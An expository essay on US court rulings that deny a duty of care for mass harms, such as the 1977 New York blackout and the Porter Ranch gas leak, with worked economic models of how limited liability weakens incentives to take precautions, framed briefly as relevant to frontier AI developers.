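# The economics of denying a duty of care for mass harms, and what it means for frontier AI developers

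## What a no-duty rule does when an accident harms a great many people

A no-duty rule is a court's ruling that, for a whole category of cases, the defendant had no legal duty to be careful toward the victims. Their negligence claims then fail, however careless the defendant was. American courts have made such rulings after blackouts, bridge collisions, chemical spills and gas leaks, often because they feared the claims would be too many or too large. Some legal economists consider these rulings a sensible way to ration court time, insurance and compensation money. Others object that the rulings weaken the incentive to take care in the activities where carelessness does the most damage. The dispute now matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because a serious failure of such a model could hurt many people who never dealt with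 its developer.

### Duty, breach and who decides

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A claimant must first show that the defendant owed a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a class of people that includes the claimant. The claimant must then show that the defendant breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would, that the breach caused the harm, that the harm was of the general type that made the conduct careless, and that the law awards damages for that kind of loss. Strict liability does not depend on carelessness, so a firm that blasts rock pays for the injuries it causes even if it took every sensible precaution.

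In most lawsuits nobody argues about duty. A driver owes a duty of care to everybody on the road, so the trial is about whether he was going too fast. Duty is disputed when a defendant asks the court to rule out a type of claim. It then matters a good deal that judges decide whether there was a duty, while juries decide whether the defendant was careless. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, sharpened that division in its Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of accident law that courts may follow or ignore. As Steenson (2023) explains, the drafters took foreseeability out of the duty question, so that the judge considers policy and the jury considers what the defendant could have foreseen.

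Judges also have a practical reason to deny a duty, because it lets them dismiss the claim on the complaint alone, before discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions. Nockleby (2020), in *When Losses Are Too Big*, thinks this explains why courts rely on duty when they could instead rule that a loss was too remote or was not the kind the law compensates. He also sees it as a fault, since the judge rules on an abstract problem while important facts may still be undisclosed in the defendant's files. The ruling covers a category, such as utilities and people who are not their customers, regardless of how a particular company behaved on the night in question.

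### The blackout and the basement stairs

The best-known ruling of this kind on bodily injury is *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co* (Kaye, 1985), from New York's highest court. On July 13, 1977, lightning hit the system of Consolidated Edison (Con Edison), which supplies electricity to New York City and Westchester County. An employee failed to follow instructions to shed load, which means cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the network running. Most of the city lost power for about 25 hours.

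Julius Strauss, who was 77, rented an apartment in Queens. An electric pump supplied the building's water, so the outage left him without running water. On the second day, he fell on the dark, defective stairs on his way to get water from the basement. Strauss had a contract with Con Edison for the electricity in his apartment, but the lighting on the stairs was covered by a separate contract between Con Edison and his landlord, Belle Realty. He sued both companies.

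By then Con Edison could no longer contest that it had been grossly negligent. Its tariff, which the state's utility regulator had approved, excused ordinary negligence, so even a customer had to prove gross negligence, a much worse failing. A grocery chain had done so in *Food Pageant, Inc. v. Consolidated Edison Co., Inc* (1981), a New York Court of Appeals case over spoiled food and lost business in a blackout that cut off about three million customers. The public record does not show that the jury identified a single cause, but the court mentioned the failure to shed load and the company's staffing decisions when it upheld the verdict. New York's courts then held Con Edison to that finding in later suits. Gross negligence was therefore settled in Strauss's favour, and he needed only to establish that Con Edison owed him a duty to get a trial on the rest of his claim.

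He lost by five votes to two. Kaye accepted that his fall may have been foreseeable, and that a company can owe a duty to people it has no contract with. But she wrote that courts also have a responsibility "to limit the legal consequences of wrongs to a controllable degree" and to guard against crushing liability, meaning damages so large that they would ruin the defendant or end its service. New York courts had refused earlier claims on that ground. In one case, the owner of a burned warehouse could not recover from a water company that had failed to keep up the pressure in a city's hydrants. In another, hourly workers could not recover the day's pay they lost when an explosion cut the power to their plant. Con Edison's fault was graver than the water company's, but Kaye did not consider it consciously culpable enough to change the result.

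Strauss had a good reply, which was that the tenants of one building are a small, known group. A lower-court judge had thought this was enough to limit liability. Kaye answered that Con Edison's arrangement with Belle Realty was the same as the one it had with millions of other customers. If the tenant could sue, so could his guests, people who make deliveries or repair equipment, shoppers in a darkened store and the occupants of an office building. She saw no rational place to stop once the court had gone beyond the contract. This is a floodgates argument, in which a court refuses one claim because allowing it would bring in too many others. She added that Con Edison was not immune, since its own customers could still recover.

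Judge Meyer, joined by Judge Jasen, dissented from Kaye's opinion. He did not dispute that policy has a place in deciding duty, but he objected that the majority had looked at only one side of the policy and had assumed the facts. He argued that Con Edison could pay the judgments by asking its regulator to let it raise rates or to cut the return to its shareholders. If it did not pay, the injured would bear the cost, or the state would through welfare. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, "the more persons injured through a tort-feasor's gross negligence … the less the responsibility". He conceded that some situations may require so perverse a result, but he wanted Con Edison to prove at a hearing before a judge that this was one of them. The judge would take evidence, much as judges already do when deciding whether a witness is competent to testify.

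Kaye rejected the hearing because, in her view, the impact of a city-wide blackout was obvious and the court was setting a rule for more than one incident. She put no figure on Con Edison's exposure, and on the evidence in the opinions, nobody tested the prediction in *Strauss* that liability would be crushing. According to Quimbee's *Koch v. Consolidated Edison Co. of New York*, a summary of a related case, the company had argued that the grocery chain's verdict was for only $40,500, while blackout claims against the company totaled more than $200 million. That was the company's own total of what claimants sought, not what they could have proved, and it does not by itself show whether the company would have failed. A hearing could also have drawn on *Impact Assessment of the 1977 New York City Blackout*, a study that Corwin and Miles (1978) prepared for the Department of Energy seven years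 before the ruling.

Later courts carried the rule further. In *Armstrong v City of New York, Inc* (Soto 2005), people who raked clams in two New Jersey bays had lost more than two weeks' work after the blackout of August 2003, when sewage from New York's treatment plants reached the shellfish beds. Con Edison submitted official reports and argued that nobody had found it negligent this time. The judge dismissed the claim against the company without deciding whether it had been negligent, because the clammers had no contract with it. Con Edison was thus in the same position towards strangers as it had been after an earlier blackout that a jury blamed on its gross negligence, although it may not have been to blame for this one.

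### Lost business in Porter Ranch

*Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (Cuéllar, 2019), a unanimous decision of the California Supreme Court, barred claims for a different kind of loss. In October 2015 gas began to leak from an underground storage site owned by the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas) beside Porter Ranch, a neighbourhood of some 30,000 people on the edge of Los Angeles. The company took four months to stop the leak. About 15,000 people moved out, and local restaurants, pharmacies, day-care centres and a martial arts school lost customers. A group of businesses sued on behalf of everyone trading within five miles. They claimed only for pure economic loss, which is lost money that does not result from injury to the claimant's own body or property.

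Cuéllar worried, as Kaye had, about liability without limit, but most of his reasoning concerns where a court could draw a line. A five-mile limit would arbitrarily let a business 4.9 miles from the leak recover but not one 5.1 miles away. A supplier ten miles away might depend entirely on Porter Ranch shops, whose employees might live anywhere in Los Angeles. The evacuation zone had moved during the leak, when SoCalGas extended its relocation programme to people beyond the first five miles. Tying liability to the zone would also give a company a reason to press for a smaller evacuation or to withhold information about the danger from officials. A limit based on time would be no easier to draw, because the businesses said that their losses were continuing, and allowing claims only from those that had closed would encourage shops to close. Cuéllar called the refusal of recovery the "least-worst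 rule" and suggested that the legislature might do better, as it had for oil spills. A California statute lets people who earn at least a quarter of their income from activities that use natural resources recover profits lost because of a spill without proving fault.

Nockleby, who discloses that he helped organise a law professors' brief to the court, thinks the court could have drawn lines at five miles, four months, and about four hundred businesses. He would keep the no-duty rule for accidents like a tunnel crash that makes thousands of commuters late, but drop it when a grossly negligent company causes an environmental disaster. His proposal is more useful for deciding who can sue over this leak than for deciding whether a supplier ten miles from the next one can. Few judges have agreed with him. Among the decisions Cuéllar reviewed, only one, from New Jersey in 1985, clearly allowed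 businesses with no physical damage to sue over an industrial accident on land.

Both courts drew on *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, in which Cardozo (1931) refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for a careless audit. He reasoned that a mere slip could expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Cardozo was writing about financial loss, but Kaye cited him in the case of a man injured when he fell downstairs.

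### Limits on claimants, on losses and on amounts

The differences between these rules matter for incentives, though people often call them all "limits on liability". *Strauss* limits who may sue, so a tenant with a broken leg has no claim even though a customer with the same injury does. The gas leak ruling limits what kind of loss counts, so anyone in Porter Ranch whose lungs or house the gas had damaged could still sue, whatever their relationship with the company. A cap on damages, usually set by a legislature, limits payments to a fixed sum without restricting who may sue or for what type of loss.

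Some invented figures show how much the three differ. Suppose injury and property damage make up 30 per cent of the harm from an accident, lost income makes up the rest, and the defendant's customers suffer a tenth of each category.

| Limit | Rule | Defendant pays after $1 billion of harm | Defendant pays after $100 million of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Customers only | $100 million | $10 million |
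| What loss counts | Injury and property damage only | $300 million | $30 million |
| How much the defendant pays | No more than $200 million in all | $200 million | $100 million |

The cap has no effect until the accident is large. The other two rules reduce liability by the same fraction in a small accident as in a catastrophe, although fear of a catastrophe is the usual reason for having them. In practice, a court may confine its rule to disasters. Kaye worded her holding to cover the blackout of a metropolis. But as Soto recounts, New York's highest court later relied again on the lack of a contract to rule against commercial tenants in the Garment Center who lost power during an important week for buyers.

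### How unusual *Strauss* is

Cuéllar explains that California courts presume a duty of care whenever carelessness causes physical harm to a person or to property, and then ask whether there is reason to depart from that presumption. He took it as given that SoCalGas owed its neighbours a duty to avoid such harm. The presumption does not extend to pure economic loss, and the Restatement makes the same distinction.

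Its rule for physical harm, which Geistfeld (2009), in *Social Value as a Policy-Based Limitation of the Ordinary Duty*, quotes from the draft of 2005, is that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of such harm ordinarily owes reasonable care. A court may remove or modify the duty only in exceptional cases, for a whole class of them, and on the strength of an "articulated countervailing principle or policy". The drafters gave five headings for such policies:

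- conflict with social norms about responsibility
- conflict with another area of law
- limits that arise from the relationship between the parties
- the competence of courts and administrative difficulty
- deference to a decision of another branch of government

The Restatement's list of policies does not include the size of the defendant's liability. A flood of claims might come under administrative difficulty, and *Strauss* might come under the relationship between the parties, but a court that followed the Restatement would at least have to say openly which policy it was relying on. Geistfeld points out that the drafters did not explain how to weigh these policies against the ordinary duty, and that critics have found the list both too broad and too narrow. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, who see negligence law as a remedy for individual wrongs, would accept only institutional reasons,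 such as the difficulty of judging the claims. Aaron Twerski finds the list narrower than the range of reasons courts actually use.

Not every court accepts the starting point either. In *Ernest Quiroz Et Ux v. Alcoa Inc*, Gould rejected the Restatement's approach to duty for Arizona and held that an employer owed the public no duty over asbestos fibres that workers had carried home on their clothes before 1970. New York's highest court said in a 2001 suit against gun makers that any extension of duty must bring social benefits greater than its costs. *Strauss* is therefore not the only decision of its kind, but such rulings are exceptions, and a defendant that injured a large number of strangers could not count on one.

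### Two economic readings of the same rulings

On the rationing reading, the claims from a mass accident can exceed the judges' time, liability insurance and defendants' assets available to meet them. A court that refuses a category of claims at the outset saves the cost of sorting them, leaves more for the remaining claimants, and may keep a useful service running. On the underdeterrence reading, a company bases its safety spending on what an accident would cost it. If the law removes part of that cost, the company spends less, and the people it then injures had no say in that decision. The trial judge in the gas leak litigation took this view, saying in a passage Cuéllar quotes that companies that do not face the full cost of their accidents "will underinvest in precautions".

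Kaye and Cuéllar both answered that objection by saying, in effect, that plenty of liability remained. Con Edison's customers could still sue. SoCalGas told the court that some 50,000 people were claiming for property damage, that it had spent about $450 million on remedial measures, and that it had agreed to pay another $120 million to settle with local authorities. Neither judge tried to work out how much liability would be enough.

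Evidence could narrow the disagreement. If firms that escape part of the cost of their accidents have more of them than similar firms that pay in full, that would support the worry about incentives. Evidence that insurers withdrew or services closed when courts widened liability would support the worry about crushing damages. It would also help to know how much of each dollar goes to handling claims rather than to victims, and whether the defendant could have paid in any case, since a company without the assets or insurance to meet a judgment already escapes part of the cost. For lost profits, it matters whether a competitor gained the business that the victim lost. And if compensation funds or bankruptcy trusts can pay very large numbers of people at a tolerable cost, a court short of time and money has alternatives to denying the injured any compensation.

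## Theory: how much liability must remain for a firm to take care

To judge whether the liability that Kaye and Cuéllar left in place was enough to keep the two companies careful, we need to know what the missing precautions would have cost and how much harm they would have prevented. We can work this out with a simple economic model of accidents.

### The accident model

Let *x* be the amount a firm spends on precautions in a year. Let *p(x)* be the chance of an accident that year, which falls as spending rises, and let *H* be the harm an accident would do. Expected harm is *p(x)H*, the harm multiplied by its chance. Society bears the cost of precautions as well as the cost of accidents, so the best level of care is the *x* that minimises

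*x + p(x)H*

The firm minimises its own costs, which may be lower. Let *s* be the recoverable share, the fraction of the total harm that victims can in practice make the injurer pay for. The firm then minimises

*x + p(x)sH*

If *s* is 100 per cent, the two sums are identical and the firm takes the right amount of care. At any lower share, it spends too little. Society gains from more spending on care until the last dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm, but a firm that pays for half the harm stops when its last dollar still prevents two dollars' worth.

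Reducing a firm's liability can affect its risk of an accident much more than its spending on safety. Suppose that every additional $10 million a year spent on safety halves the chance of an accident. A firm that pays for half the harm will spend $10 million less than it would under full liability and run twice the risk. One that pays for a tenth will spend about $33 million less and run ten times the risk, provided that it would have spent at least $33 million under full liability.

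This version of the model describes strict liability, where the firm pays its share of every accident however careful it was. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar 2000), a survey of the economic literature, treats John Prather Brown's 1973 model as the benchmark for later work. It also reports that a firm that escapes liability for harm it could have prevented takes too little care under strict liability, but may or may not do so under negligence.

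### The Hand formula

Negligence law uses a version of the first sum. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke adrift in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand wrote that liability depends on whether B is less than PL. B is the burden of a precaution that would remove the risk, P is the probability of injury and L is the loss. As Hylton explains in *Duty in Tort Law* (2006), the economic case for the formula is that people should take care whenever care costs less than the injuries it avoids. A precaution that passes the Hand test lowers *x + p(x)H*.

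Under a negligence rule, a firm that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it compares the cost of meeting the standard with the damages it can expect to pay for falling short. Currie and MacLeod (2024), in *Savage Tables and Tort Law*, call it a central result of the model that a negligence standard gives people an incentive to do what is best for society, although they propose an alternative model. The result normally requires a careless firm to pay for all of the harm, but Porat (2011), in *Misalignments in Tort Law*, points out that a smaller payment is enough when a precaution is very cheap compared with the harm it prevents.

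Courts seldom do this arithmetic. Porat cites scholars who argue that American courts rarely mention the formula, and others who note that most states' standard jury instructions omit it. He replies that courts still weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk in some rough way, which is enough for his argument. Geistfeld (2011), in *The Principle of Misalignment*, adds that the formula leaves open how to value an injury, so a court could use it without assigning the injury a market price.

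### A $5 billion disaster

Suppose a disaster would do $5 billion of harm, and a firm that takes no precautions has a 2 per cent chance of causing one each year. Expected harm is then $100 million a year. Precaution A costs $10 million a year and cuts the chance to 1 per cent, so it prevents $50 million of expected harm a year and easily passes the Hand test.

Under strict liability, A saves the firm a share *s* of that $50 million. A costs $10 million, so the firm buys it only if *s* exceeds 20 per cent.

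Under negligence, the threshold depends on which accidents a careless firm, meaning one without A, pays for. If it pays for all of them, its damages are *s* times $100 million, while a firm with A pays none. The recoverable share then needs to exceed only 10 per cent for the firm to adopt A. But half of those accidents would have happened even with A. If the careless firm pays only for the other half, its damages are *s* times $50 million, and the threshold returns to 20 per cent.

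Now suppose that only the firm's contract customers may sue and that they suffer 5 per cent of the loss. Without A, the firm can expect to pay at most $5 million a year. That is less than A costs, so the firm takes no care under any of these rules.

Precaution B costs another $30 million a year, works only alongside A, and cuts the chance of an accident from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. It prevents $40 million of expected harm, so due care requires both. Under strict liability, the firm adds B only if *s* exceeds 75 per cent. Under negligence, if a careless firm is liable for every accident, a firm with A alone spends $10 million on precaution and expects to pay *s* times $50 million in damages. Buying both precautions costs $40 million and ends its liability, so the firm buys both only if *s* exceeds 60 per cent.

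| Rule | Share needed for A, if due care requires only A | Share needed for A, if due care requires both | Share needed for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Negligence, careless firm pays for every accident | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Negligence, careless firm pays only for accidents that due care would have prevented | 20% | 20% | 75% |

Under strict liability, a firm will take a precaution only if the recoverable share of the harm is at least the precaution's cost divided by the harm it prevents. As the recoverable share falls, the firm first gives up the worthwhile precautions that cost most relative to the harm they prevent. If a ruling barred claims for lost income but left 30 per cent of the harm recoverable, the firm would still take precaution A but not B. A $200 million cap on damages would leave only 4 per cent of a $5 billion loss recoverable, and the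 firm would take neither.

A firm that gives up only B is five times as likely to cause a disaster as it should be, though it may look responsible because it spends $10 million a year on safety and has halved its risk. The net cost to society is only $10 million a year, because expected harm rises by $40 million but the firm saves $30 million on precautions. Losing A as well costs society another $40 million a year net. This difference gives some support to courts that trim liability a little, though the victims bear the additional harm while the firm keeps the savings.

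A stricter standard can also backfire when the recoverable share is low. Suppose a firm pays for 15 per cent of the harm, under the rule that makes a careless firm liable for every accident. If due care requires only precaution A, the firm spends $10 million on it to avoid $15 million in damages. If due care requires both precautions, a firm that takes only A spends $10 million and still expects to pay $7.5 million in damages. That total of $17.5 million is more than the $15 million it would pay if it took no precautions, so it does better to take none.

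### The jump in liability at the due-care line

Under negligence, a firm can still have reason to take due care when some claimants are missing, because due care also frees it from liability for the accidents that care does not prevent. If due care requires only A, a firm that buys A escapes liability for both the $50 million of expected harm that A prevents and the $50 million that remains. Its expected damages therefore drop suddenly when it meets the standard, by its share of the remaining harm. If due care requires both precautions, only $10 million of expected harm remains, so the drop is smaller and the threshold falls only from 75 to 60 per cent. So the drop helps least where due care would remove nearly all of the danger.

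Some economists doubt that liability should jump at all. Ben-Shahar recounts an example from Kahan's *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule* (1989). A stadium should have a ten-foot fence, but the owner builds a nine-foot one. If a ball flies out at eleven feet and hurts somebody, the proper fence would not have stopped it, so the owner's carelessness did not cause the injury. He is liable only for injuries from balls that pass between nine and ten feet. His liability therefore rises gradually from zero as the fence gets lower, rather than jumping as soon as the fence is under ten feet. Kahan considered this the ordinary law of causation, and Ben-Shahar agrees that economists had overlooked it in most of their models.

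Six years earlier, Grady had compared the two rules in *A New Positive Economic Theory of Negligence* (1983). He showed that a firm that knows exactly what the standard requires, and faces full damages, will meet it under either rule. The rules differ when the firm is uncertain about the standard. If a careless firm pays for every accident, falling slightly short is very expensive and slightly exceeding the standard is cheap, so firms add a margin of safety. Grady called this the "sword of Damocles" effect. If the firm pays only for accidents that care would have prevented, falling slightly short costs it little, while every dollar spent beyond the standard is wasted, so it will tend to take less care than the standard requires.

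He had a good argument that firms are often uncertain about the right level of care. A dam owner who builds the walls 110 feet high when they should be 120 may face expected damages of only $100,000, which limits what the owner will spend to find out the right height. If the dam overflows and does $1 million of damage, both sides have reason to spend far more on the same question at trial, so the court will know the right height better than the owner did.

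Porat agrees with Kahan and Grady, and assumes that there is no jump when courts apply the causation rules properly. He notes that Robert Cooter, who described the jump in 1982, later attributed it to courts' incomplete information and to causes that can only be stated as probabilities. Those conditions are fairly common. A witness may have seen how high the ball was, but after a blackout it may be impossible to tell whether better precautions would have prevented it.

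A claimant must then show that the omitted precautions would more likely than not have prevented the disaster. Precaution A prevents exactly half of all disasters, which is just short of that standard. If statistics were the only evidence, a firm that was careless in omitting A would win every case and pay nothing, even if every victim could sue. If due care required both precautions, claimants would win every case against a firm that had neither or only A, including cases where care would have made no difference. Both precautions together would have prevented 90 per cent of the disasters at a firm with neither, and B would have prevented 80 per cent of those at a firm with only A. The jump in liability would therefore return. Grady mentions that courts already ask for less independent proof of causation when the omission greatly multiplied the chance of an accident.

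Claimants also have some influence over the outcome through the precaution they choose to complain about. Fennell, in *Accidents and Aggregates* (2018), imagines a cricket ball that leaves an unfenced field just under eight feet up and kills a pedestrian. An eight-foot fence would have cost $1,000 and prevented $1,200 of expected harm, so the cricket club looks careless. But the first six feet would cost $800 and prevent $1,100 of harm, while the last two would cost $200 and prevent only $100. A court that considers the fence in parts would require only six feet, which would not have stopped the ball, so the club would win. Fennell nevertheless favours treating the fence as a whole. In her view, having no liability beyond the due-care line also distorts behaviour when the line is uncertain, and a looser test of causation can offset that distortion.

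Defenders of no-duty rules could also use the jump in their argument. If it leads firms to take too much care, refusing some claimants would shrink it and might bring care closer to the right level. Porat accepts that reducing liability can be efficient where injurers are overcautious, but regards this as a special case. Someone would have to show that the firms in question spend too much on care, and a court would have to avoid cutting liability too far, since in the example any share of 60 per cent or less loses B. Porat cites John Calfee and Richard Craswell, who argue that uncertain injurers take more care than the standard requires when expected damages are high but may take less when damages are low. Miceli (2006) found that when injurers differ in what care costs them, a single standard distorts their choices. He would set a high standard and let liability rise gradually as an injurer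 falls further below it, which would soften the jump without refusing any claimant.

### Whether courts count the losses of people who cannot sue

So far the standard of care has depended on all $5 billion of harm, although only some of the victims could collect. A court might instead count only the losses for which it would award damages. Porat gives the example of a precaution that costs 7 and prevents harm of 10, half of which is emotional distress that the law does not compensate. An injurer who omits the precaution is careless if the distress counts, since 7 is less than 10, but not if it is excluded, since 7 is more than 5. Porat says he is not certain which answer courts would give.

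In the $5 billion case, if courts counted only recoverable losses, they would require A only when *s* exceeds 20 per cent and B only when it exceeds 75 per cent. Those are the thresholds under strict liability, so negligence would lose its advantage of inducing care even when many victims cannot sue. Suppose again that only customers, who bear 5 per cent of the loss, may sue. A court would compare A's $10 million cost with only $2.5 million of prevented harm and find that the firm acted reasonably in omitting it. The customers would then lose their cases too, because a ruling meant to bar claims by strangers would have lowered the standard of care the firm owed to everyone.

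Geistfeld's account of duty leads to that result because it holds that the duty determines which risks enter the standard of care. A harm outside the duty is therefore not counted in deciding what precautions were reasonable. He considers it seriously inefficient that courts have used limits on duty to bar most claims for stand-alone emotional and financial harm. Courts could have counted those harms in the standard of care and denied damages for them on grounds of causation.

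Juries may not follow the doctrine's logic. The same control room serves a utility's customers and everyone else in the city, and a jury hearing a grocer's claim over spoiled food will know that the whole city was dark. The jury is unlikely to work out what load-shedding was worth to customers alone. Neither Porat nor Geistfeld offers data on what juries do. Coleman (2012), replying to Porat, doubts that thinking about such mismatches helps anyone understand negligence law at all.

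The law requires people to take care to avoid killing others, and so counts the pleasures of life that a dead person loses, but Geistfeld points out that in most American states nobody can recover damages for this large loss. In a disaster that kills many people, the recoverable share of the loss would therefore be below 100 per cent even if every family could sue. He argues that firms still aren't free to pay damages instead of taking care, because a firm that deliberately did so would risk punitive damages and perhaps prosecution. Porat answers that courts do not routinely impose either in the cases he discusses, where the care required and the damages owed are based on different losses.

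Punitive damages would also have to be very large to replace the missing claimants. If customers bear 5 per cent of the loss, their total awards would have to be more than 12 times their losses to make B worth buying when a careless firm pays for every accident, and more than 15 times when it pays only for those that care would have prevented. The Supreme Court held in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, although it may consider their injuries when judging how reprehensible the conduct was.

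### Applying the thresholds to a real company

A court can use the model to work out what would have to be true for the remaining liability to be enough. To decide whether those conditions hold for a particular company, the court needs evidence of the costs, the probabilities and the recoverable share.

A company that would itself lose money in a disaster needs a smaller recoverable share before it takes care. SoCalGas, for instance, bore the cost of its remedial measures whether or not neighbouring businesses could sue. If the $5 billion disaster would also cost the firm itself $500 million, then under strict liability it would buy A once *s* exceeded 10 per cent, and both precautions once *s* exceeded 65 per cent. A firm that feared for its equipment or reputation might therefore take a good deal of care even with few claimants, though this one would still buy nothing at a recoverable share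 of 5 per cent.

The model also leaves out the precautions victims can take. Friedman (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame*, argues that when both sides can prevent an accident, the traditional negligence rules give both the right incentives only under unrealistically ideal conditions. He would divide the loss according to how much each side's actions raised the probability of the accident. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* proposes something similar for harm to third parties, but keeps the Hand formula for people who deal with each other voluntarily. Kaye made much the same distinction, but left third parties with no claim against the utility. The thresholds also don't cover how much of a risky activity a firm undertakes, which economists treat separately from how carefully the firm does it.

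The precautions missing in *Strauss* would probably have taken very different amounts of liability to induce. Training an operator to shed load when told to costs little compared with a blackout, so the threat of customers' claims might well have been enough to persuade Con Edison to do it. Inducing the company to build a spare transmission line might have required letting nearly all of the victims sue. Con Edison's tariff complicates the comparison because the company was liable to its customers only for gross negligence. Porat shows that when the standard of care is too low, even full damages do not induce a firm to exceed it. Letting more customers sue would therefore not have induced Con Edison to do more than avoid gross negligence.

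## Theory: the cost of processing claims as a reason to refuse them

The model so far includes no litigation costs. In practice, both sides pay lawyers and experts, witnesses lose days of work, and taxpayers fund the courts. A defender of a no-duty rule can therefore accept that the rule reduces care, but argue that the litigation needed to induce more care would cost more than that care is worth.

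### What a claimant leaves out

Defenders of these rules can use an argument from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit* (Shavell 1982) starts from the fact that a person deciding whether to sue considers only his own legal expenses. Suppose a claimant can win $300 by spending $100, and his case will cost the defendant and the court another $200. He will sue because he gains $200. But the damages only move $300 from one party to the other, so unless the prospect of such suits prevents accidents, society spends $300 on legal costs and gets nothing in return.

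The claimant also ignores any accidents that the threat of his suit prevents, since most of that benefit goes to other people. So there can be too few suits as well as too many. If a loss is $90 and suing costs $100, nobody sues, and a firm that could have prevented the loss for a dollar has no reason to. Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, found the same mismatch in decisions about whether to settle and how much to spend on a trial.

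Shavell's *The Level of Litigation* (1999) mentions public policies that discourage suits, such as ceilings on damages, and others that encourage them, such as legal aid. A law professor writing on the blog Baseline Scenario thinks it highly likely that Americans bring too few lawsuits, which leaves injurers with too little reason to invest in safety. Shavell's argument can be used to test whether people bring too many or too few claims of a particular class, but it doesn't settle the question for lawsuits in general.

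### When claims are worth allowing

Let *p₀* be the yearly chance of an accident if a court refuses the claims, and *p₁* the lower chance if it allows them. Let *c* be the extra amount the firm then spends on precautions each year. Let *T* be the total cost, to both sides and the court, of handling the claims from one accident. If *H* is again the harm an accident does, the claims are worth allowing when

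*(p₀ − p₁)H > c + p₁T*

The left side is the harm the claims prevent. The right side is the cost of the precautions plus the cost of litigating the accidents that still happen.

Suppose the firm in the $5 billion disaster will adopt precaution A only if strangers can sue. The precaution costs $10 million a year and halves the firm's 2 per cent risk. The strangers' claims are worth allowing unless handling them after a disaster would cost more than $4 billion, or 80 cents per dollar of harm.

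The case for refusing claims is much stronger when the remaining claims are enough to make the firm take the same precautions. A court that wanted to ration litigation would look for claims it could refuse on this ground. Under strict liability, for example, claims for 30 per cent of the harm were enough to make the firm buy precaution A. Adding lost-income claims for another 30 per cent would still not make it buy precaution B, so the whole cost of handling them would be wasted.

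The size of each claim also matters. The two invented accidents below each do $300 million of harm. In both, allowing the claims makes the firm spend another $500,000 a year on precautions, which cuts the chance of an accident from 2 to 1 per cent.

| | A million people lose $300 each | 300 people lose $1 million each |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of proving the firm's fault | $10 million | $10 million |
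| Cost of proving each person's causation and loss | $300 each, $300 million in all | $100,000 each, $30 million in all |
| Expected handling cost per year | $3.1 million | $0.4 million |
| Extra precautions per year | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Expected harm prevented per year | $3 million | $3 million |
| Result of allowing the claims | Net cost of $0.6 million | Net gain of $2.1 million |

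So there is a sound economic case for refusing the million small claims, even though they add up to as much harm as the 300 large ones.

### Whether a large number of claims makes each one dearer

The cost of processing claims has two parts, and only one grows with the number of claimants. Judges who use a floodgates argument usually infer from the number of claims alone that processing them would be too costly. But a court needs to establish only once that the firm was careless, and every claimant can use the finding. The cause and extent of each claimant's injury must be established separately. Julius Strauss, for example, could rely on the grocery chain's verdict to show gross negligence, but somebody would still have had to find out whether he fell because of the dark, the defective stairs or his own haste, and how badly he was hurt.

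With the same invented costs as before, the handling cost per dollar of harm changes with the number of claimants as follows.

| Number of claimants | Each lost $300 | Each lost $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $334 | $0.20 |
| 10,000 | $4.33 | $0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | $1.03 | $0.10 |

The cost per dollar of loss falls as the number of claimants rises, toward a floor equal to the cost of handling one person's evidence divided by that person's loss. That floor is a dollar for the small claims and ten cents for the severe ones. So on this model, if a court would be right to hear a claim from a few people, a large number of claimants is no reason to refuse it. Grouping the claims may lower the floor by letting a court decide some individual questions together.

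Once the numbers are large, whether claims are worth hearing depends on how the floor compares with the accidents prevented. Leaving aside the cost of precautions, if allowing the claims halves the risk, they are worth hearing as long as handling one costs less than the loss it concerns. If allowing them cuts the risk by only a tenth, handling must cost less than about 11 per cent of the loss, and the severe claims in the table barely meet that condition. Anyone who thinks that liability does little to make firms careful should therefore doubt that large claims are worth hearing, as well as small ones.

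The inequality also puts no value on compensation. That is a reasonable simplification when a household has lost the contents of its freezer, but it omits a large benefit when someone can no longer work. A sum that a company's shareholders would hardly notice may determine whether that person keeps their home. If they have no insurance of their own, that benefit is another reason to hear their claim.

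A rule built on this theory would bar claims for small losses and allow claims for severe ones. New York's no-fault law works similarly for car accidents, generally allowing people to sue over pain and suffering only if they were seriously injured. *Strauss* instead makes the right to sue depend on a contract with the utility. A Con Edison customer with a modest loss of business may sue if he can prove gross negligence, while a visitor who breaks his back on the stairs may not. That result is hard to defend as a way to save legal costs.

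### How much of the money reaches victims

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *New Study US Tort System Costs 443 Billion* (2022) put the cost of the American tort system in 2020 at $443 billion, or 2.1 per cent of national output. Claimants received 53 cents of each dollar, which implies that about $208 billion went on litigation and other expenses. The underlying study, the Chamber's *Tort Costs in America*, used insurance data and an estimate of what self-insured companies paid. A third edition (2024), which the consulting firm Brattle Group wrote for the Chamber's Institute for Legal Reform, put the 2022 cost at $529 billion.

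The Chamber represents businesses, which are often the defendants in these suits, and its institute campaigns to limit their liability. The Institute for Legal Reform's *ILR Research Review* (2025) lists legal changes for state officials, with a section on damages "run wild". Lucas (2024), who directs the institute's research, discussed the third edition when it came out under the heading "Lawsuits Are Out of Control". The institute therefore has an interest in finding a high total cost and a low share for claimants. It stresses that costs grew by 7.1 per cent a year between 2016 and 2022, but its totals for 2020 and 2022 were both 2.1 per cent of output. Most of each total is compensation, which transfers money between parties without using up resources.

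Even so, 53 cents of each dollar spent is a poor share to reach victims, and defenders of no-duty rules can cite it. At that rate, overhead is about 89 cents for every dollar a victim receives. If that held for every claim, and awards matched losses, allowing claims would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than 47 per cent of accidents, before counting the cost of precautions or the value of compensation.

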